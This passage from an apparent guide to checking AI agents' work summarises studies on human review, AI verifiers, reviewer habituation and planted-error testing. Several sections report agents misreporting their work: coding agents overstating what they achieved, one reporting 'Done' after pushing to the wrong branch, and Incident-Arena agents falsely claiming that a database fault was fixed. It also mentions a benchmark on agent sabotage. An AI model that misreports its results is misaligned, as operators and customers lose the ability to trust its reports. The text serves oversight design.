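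Attention to the code itself may fade too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects in 2025. These reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and the study did not measure the code's quality directly.

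### What to send to people, and what to show them

People help most where they are better than the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. But when people were better than the AI, the combination beat both.

One way to find such cases is to pick the ones where the AI is unsure and send only those to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind, where the task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences from AI answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of several people judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. When people rated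 those 280 and the AI rated the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

They then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's output. Seeing search results and quotations from sources raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on sentences that the AI had judged wrongly. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people follow its mistakes. With only the evidence and a majority vote, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

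Once the participants had gained practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone. A team that builds an assistant for its reviewers would therefore have to keep testing whether it still helps.

Research on court cases also supports showing people where to look. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites relevant passages for people checking whether a creditor has met the requirements for winning a case by default. Accuracy rose by 6.0%, and the time spent on each requirement fell by more than 25%.

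Sending uncertain cases to people works less well on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on eight sets of questions, including sets on long documents, expert knowledge and deception. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify them. The participants were online workers, so specialists might have improved accuracy more.

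Unlike those participants, the shop's staff can decide what the shop's rules mean. When Sanayei and colleagues examined the 65 criteria on which their verifier disagreed with people, all but three of the disagreements were about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. If reviewers keep disagreeing about a rule, a manager can settle the question by rewriting it, which is a much better use of a person's time than approving each refund.

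### Five kinds of work

The table applies the four questions to different tasks. The last column separates what the evidence supports from what rests on reasoning.

| Work | First check | Second check | When to involve a person | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money moved | Code compares the provider's record with the order | A model compares the payment with the request and the policy | Large payments that are hard to recover, or an unclear policy | Evidence from simulations for the checks; reasoning for the person |
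| Code changed | Tests, plus a script that confirms which changes arrived where | An AI reviewer that can run the code | The plan, and risky changes to live systems | Evidence for the checks; reasoning for the person |
| Research findings | Code recalculates figures from the data | An AI auditor with the full record of the work | Missing information, and whether the conclusion follows | Evidence for the checks; one very small test with people |
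| Tone and advice | A model applies written criteria | Another model compares factual statements with their sources | Advice that could do serious harm, and a sample of the rest | Mostly reasoning |
| Suspected intent | Logs and system state establish what happened | A model reads the chain of thought together with the actions | Before anyone acts on a conclusion about intent | Evidence for the second check; reasoning for the person |

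Checks on a coding agent's work need to cover more than whether it passes tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it identified overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done". But it had uploaded its changes to a new branch (a separate copy of the code) in the main project, while the request it was meant to update used a branch somewhere else. A script could have caught the mistake by comparing the two locations.

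Code checks research findings very accurately, but it can check only a small share of them. In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) planted 553 errors in reported tables. Their tests caught all of them and raised no false alarms on 19 correct claims. With the same evidence, one AI judge caught 342 errors and another, which had a calculator, caught 319. But of 243 claims in 33 sets of research records, only 54 had both a test that faithfully represented the claim and the evidence to run it, so the other 189 have to be checked another way.

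The case for involving a person is weakest when it comes to judging intent. On 64 questions from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark about sabotage by agents, a majority vote of Xu and colleagues' participants was right 42% of the time, while the AI was right 58% of the time. The two did about equally well in a game of hidden roles. A person should be involved because somebody has to take responsibility for withdrawing an agent or accusing its developer, and can order further tests first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly argues that escalating any case can't produce an accountable verdict if nobody is responsible for the decision.

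### When the record and the agent disagree

Suppose the agent reports that it refunded $40, but the provider's records show no refund. Those records are much better evidence than the agent's message, but the check could be wrong. The shop should stop the agent from trying again, since a second call could pay the customer twice if the first is only delayed. Once the normal processing time has passed, the shop should then query the provider again by reference number and confirm that it is looking at the right account.

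Faulty records are not rare. In He and colleagues' study, eight research claims failed their tests. Two failures exposed errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed. Four came from mistakes in the records that software had compiled from the papers. In another test, the software had swapped two column headings, and the published claim was correct.

The state can also change between the agent's check and the monitor's. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent made a test write that succeeded before the fault returned, then reported that it had resolved the fault. The agents had evidence for these reports, but a second test a minute later would have shown the problem. Checks of the final outcome caught all 11 false reports.

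If the conflict remains, the shop should judge the action and the report separately, as *HINTBench* (2026) recommends for labelling agents' errors. If the refund tool returned an error and the agent then announced success, the agent misreported the result. If the tool returned success, the agent repeated what the tool returned, and an engineer should check the tool. The customer needs a correction in both cases.

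A verifier has to compare the agent's actions with the system state explicitly, because it can have evidence of both and still miss a conflict between them. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in which an agent's action appeared to work but changed nothing. Two verifiers they tested for comparison had the full transcript, and one could also inspect the final state, but both flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Their own verifier, which compares the action with the state, got all of these cases right.

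A person who takes over the case should receive the provider's record, the tool's reply and the agent's message side by side. The agent's explanation can contain a useful lead, such as a different reference number, but it shouldn't count as evidence until someone has checked it.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The cost formula requires a catch rate. The surest way to measure it is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. This method works for scripts, AI reviewers and people.

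The test needs clean copies as well as faulty ones, to measure how often a reviewer raises false alarms. Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of agent runs, planting a fault in one run of each pair. Their verifier flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. A reviewer that read only the agent's final response flagged 51% of the faulty runs but 68% of the clean ones.

The errors also have to vary in kind and difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system then caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that no system found were deletions. A test on refunds could likewise remove the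 agent's check for an earlier refund, as well as change $40 to $400.

An AI reviewer's average detection rate can hide a serious weakness. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that one AI reviewer caught 53% of the planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 9% of the faulty citations. A team that relied on it to check citations would miss most of the faulty ones.

Giving every reviewer the same planted errors also shows how much the errors they catch overlap. Litvak's systems together caught 93 errors, 22 more than the best one alone, so a second reviewer would have been well worth adding. But the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were correct. Without that number, nobody can work out how much work false alarms would create.

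*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find planted errors with and without AI help. Eight people had an hour to review a paper that an AI research system had produced. Four received the paper and the code, and the other four could also question an AI auditor with access to the full record of the research. People with the auditor found an average of 3.50 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others. The group with the auditor reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched a planted error. The rest may have been real problems or false alarms. With only four people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is plausible. In a related test, an AI auditor's F1 score for finding altered claims fell from 0.97 with the record of the work to 0.27 with only the report.

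A shop can learn something useful from a small test with planted errors, but the estimate will be imprecise. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, its true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. In the invented example, missed harm would be about $16,500 at the lower rate and $5,600 at the higher one. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones, so the shop should add every real mistake it finds to the collection.

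Testing of human reviewers should continue during ordinary work, because people who pass in their first week may be approving everything by the tenth. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and giving a second look to long unbroken runs of approvals, though they tested neither. An occasional planted error would measure directly whether attention has slipped, and would give people practice at handling failures they rarely see. The shop must make sure that approving a planted error has no effect, as Anthropic did by changing only the text of the prompt, so that no dangerous command ever ran.
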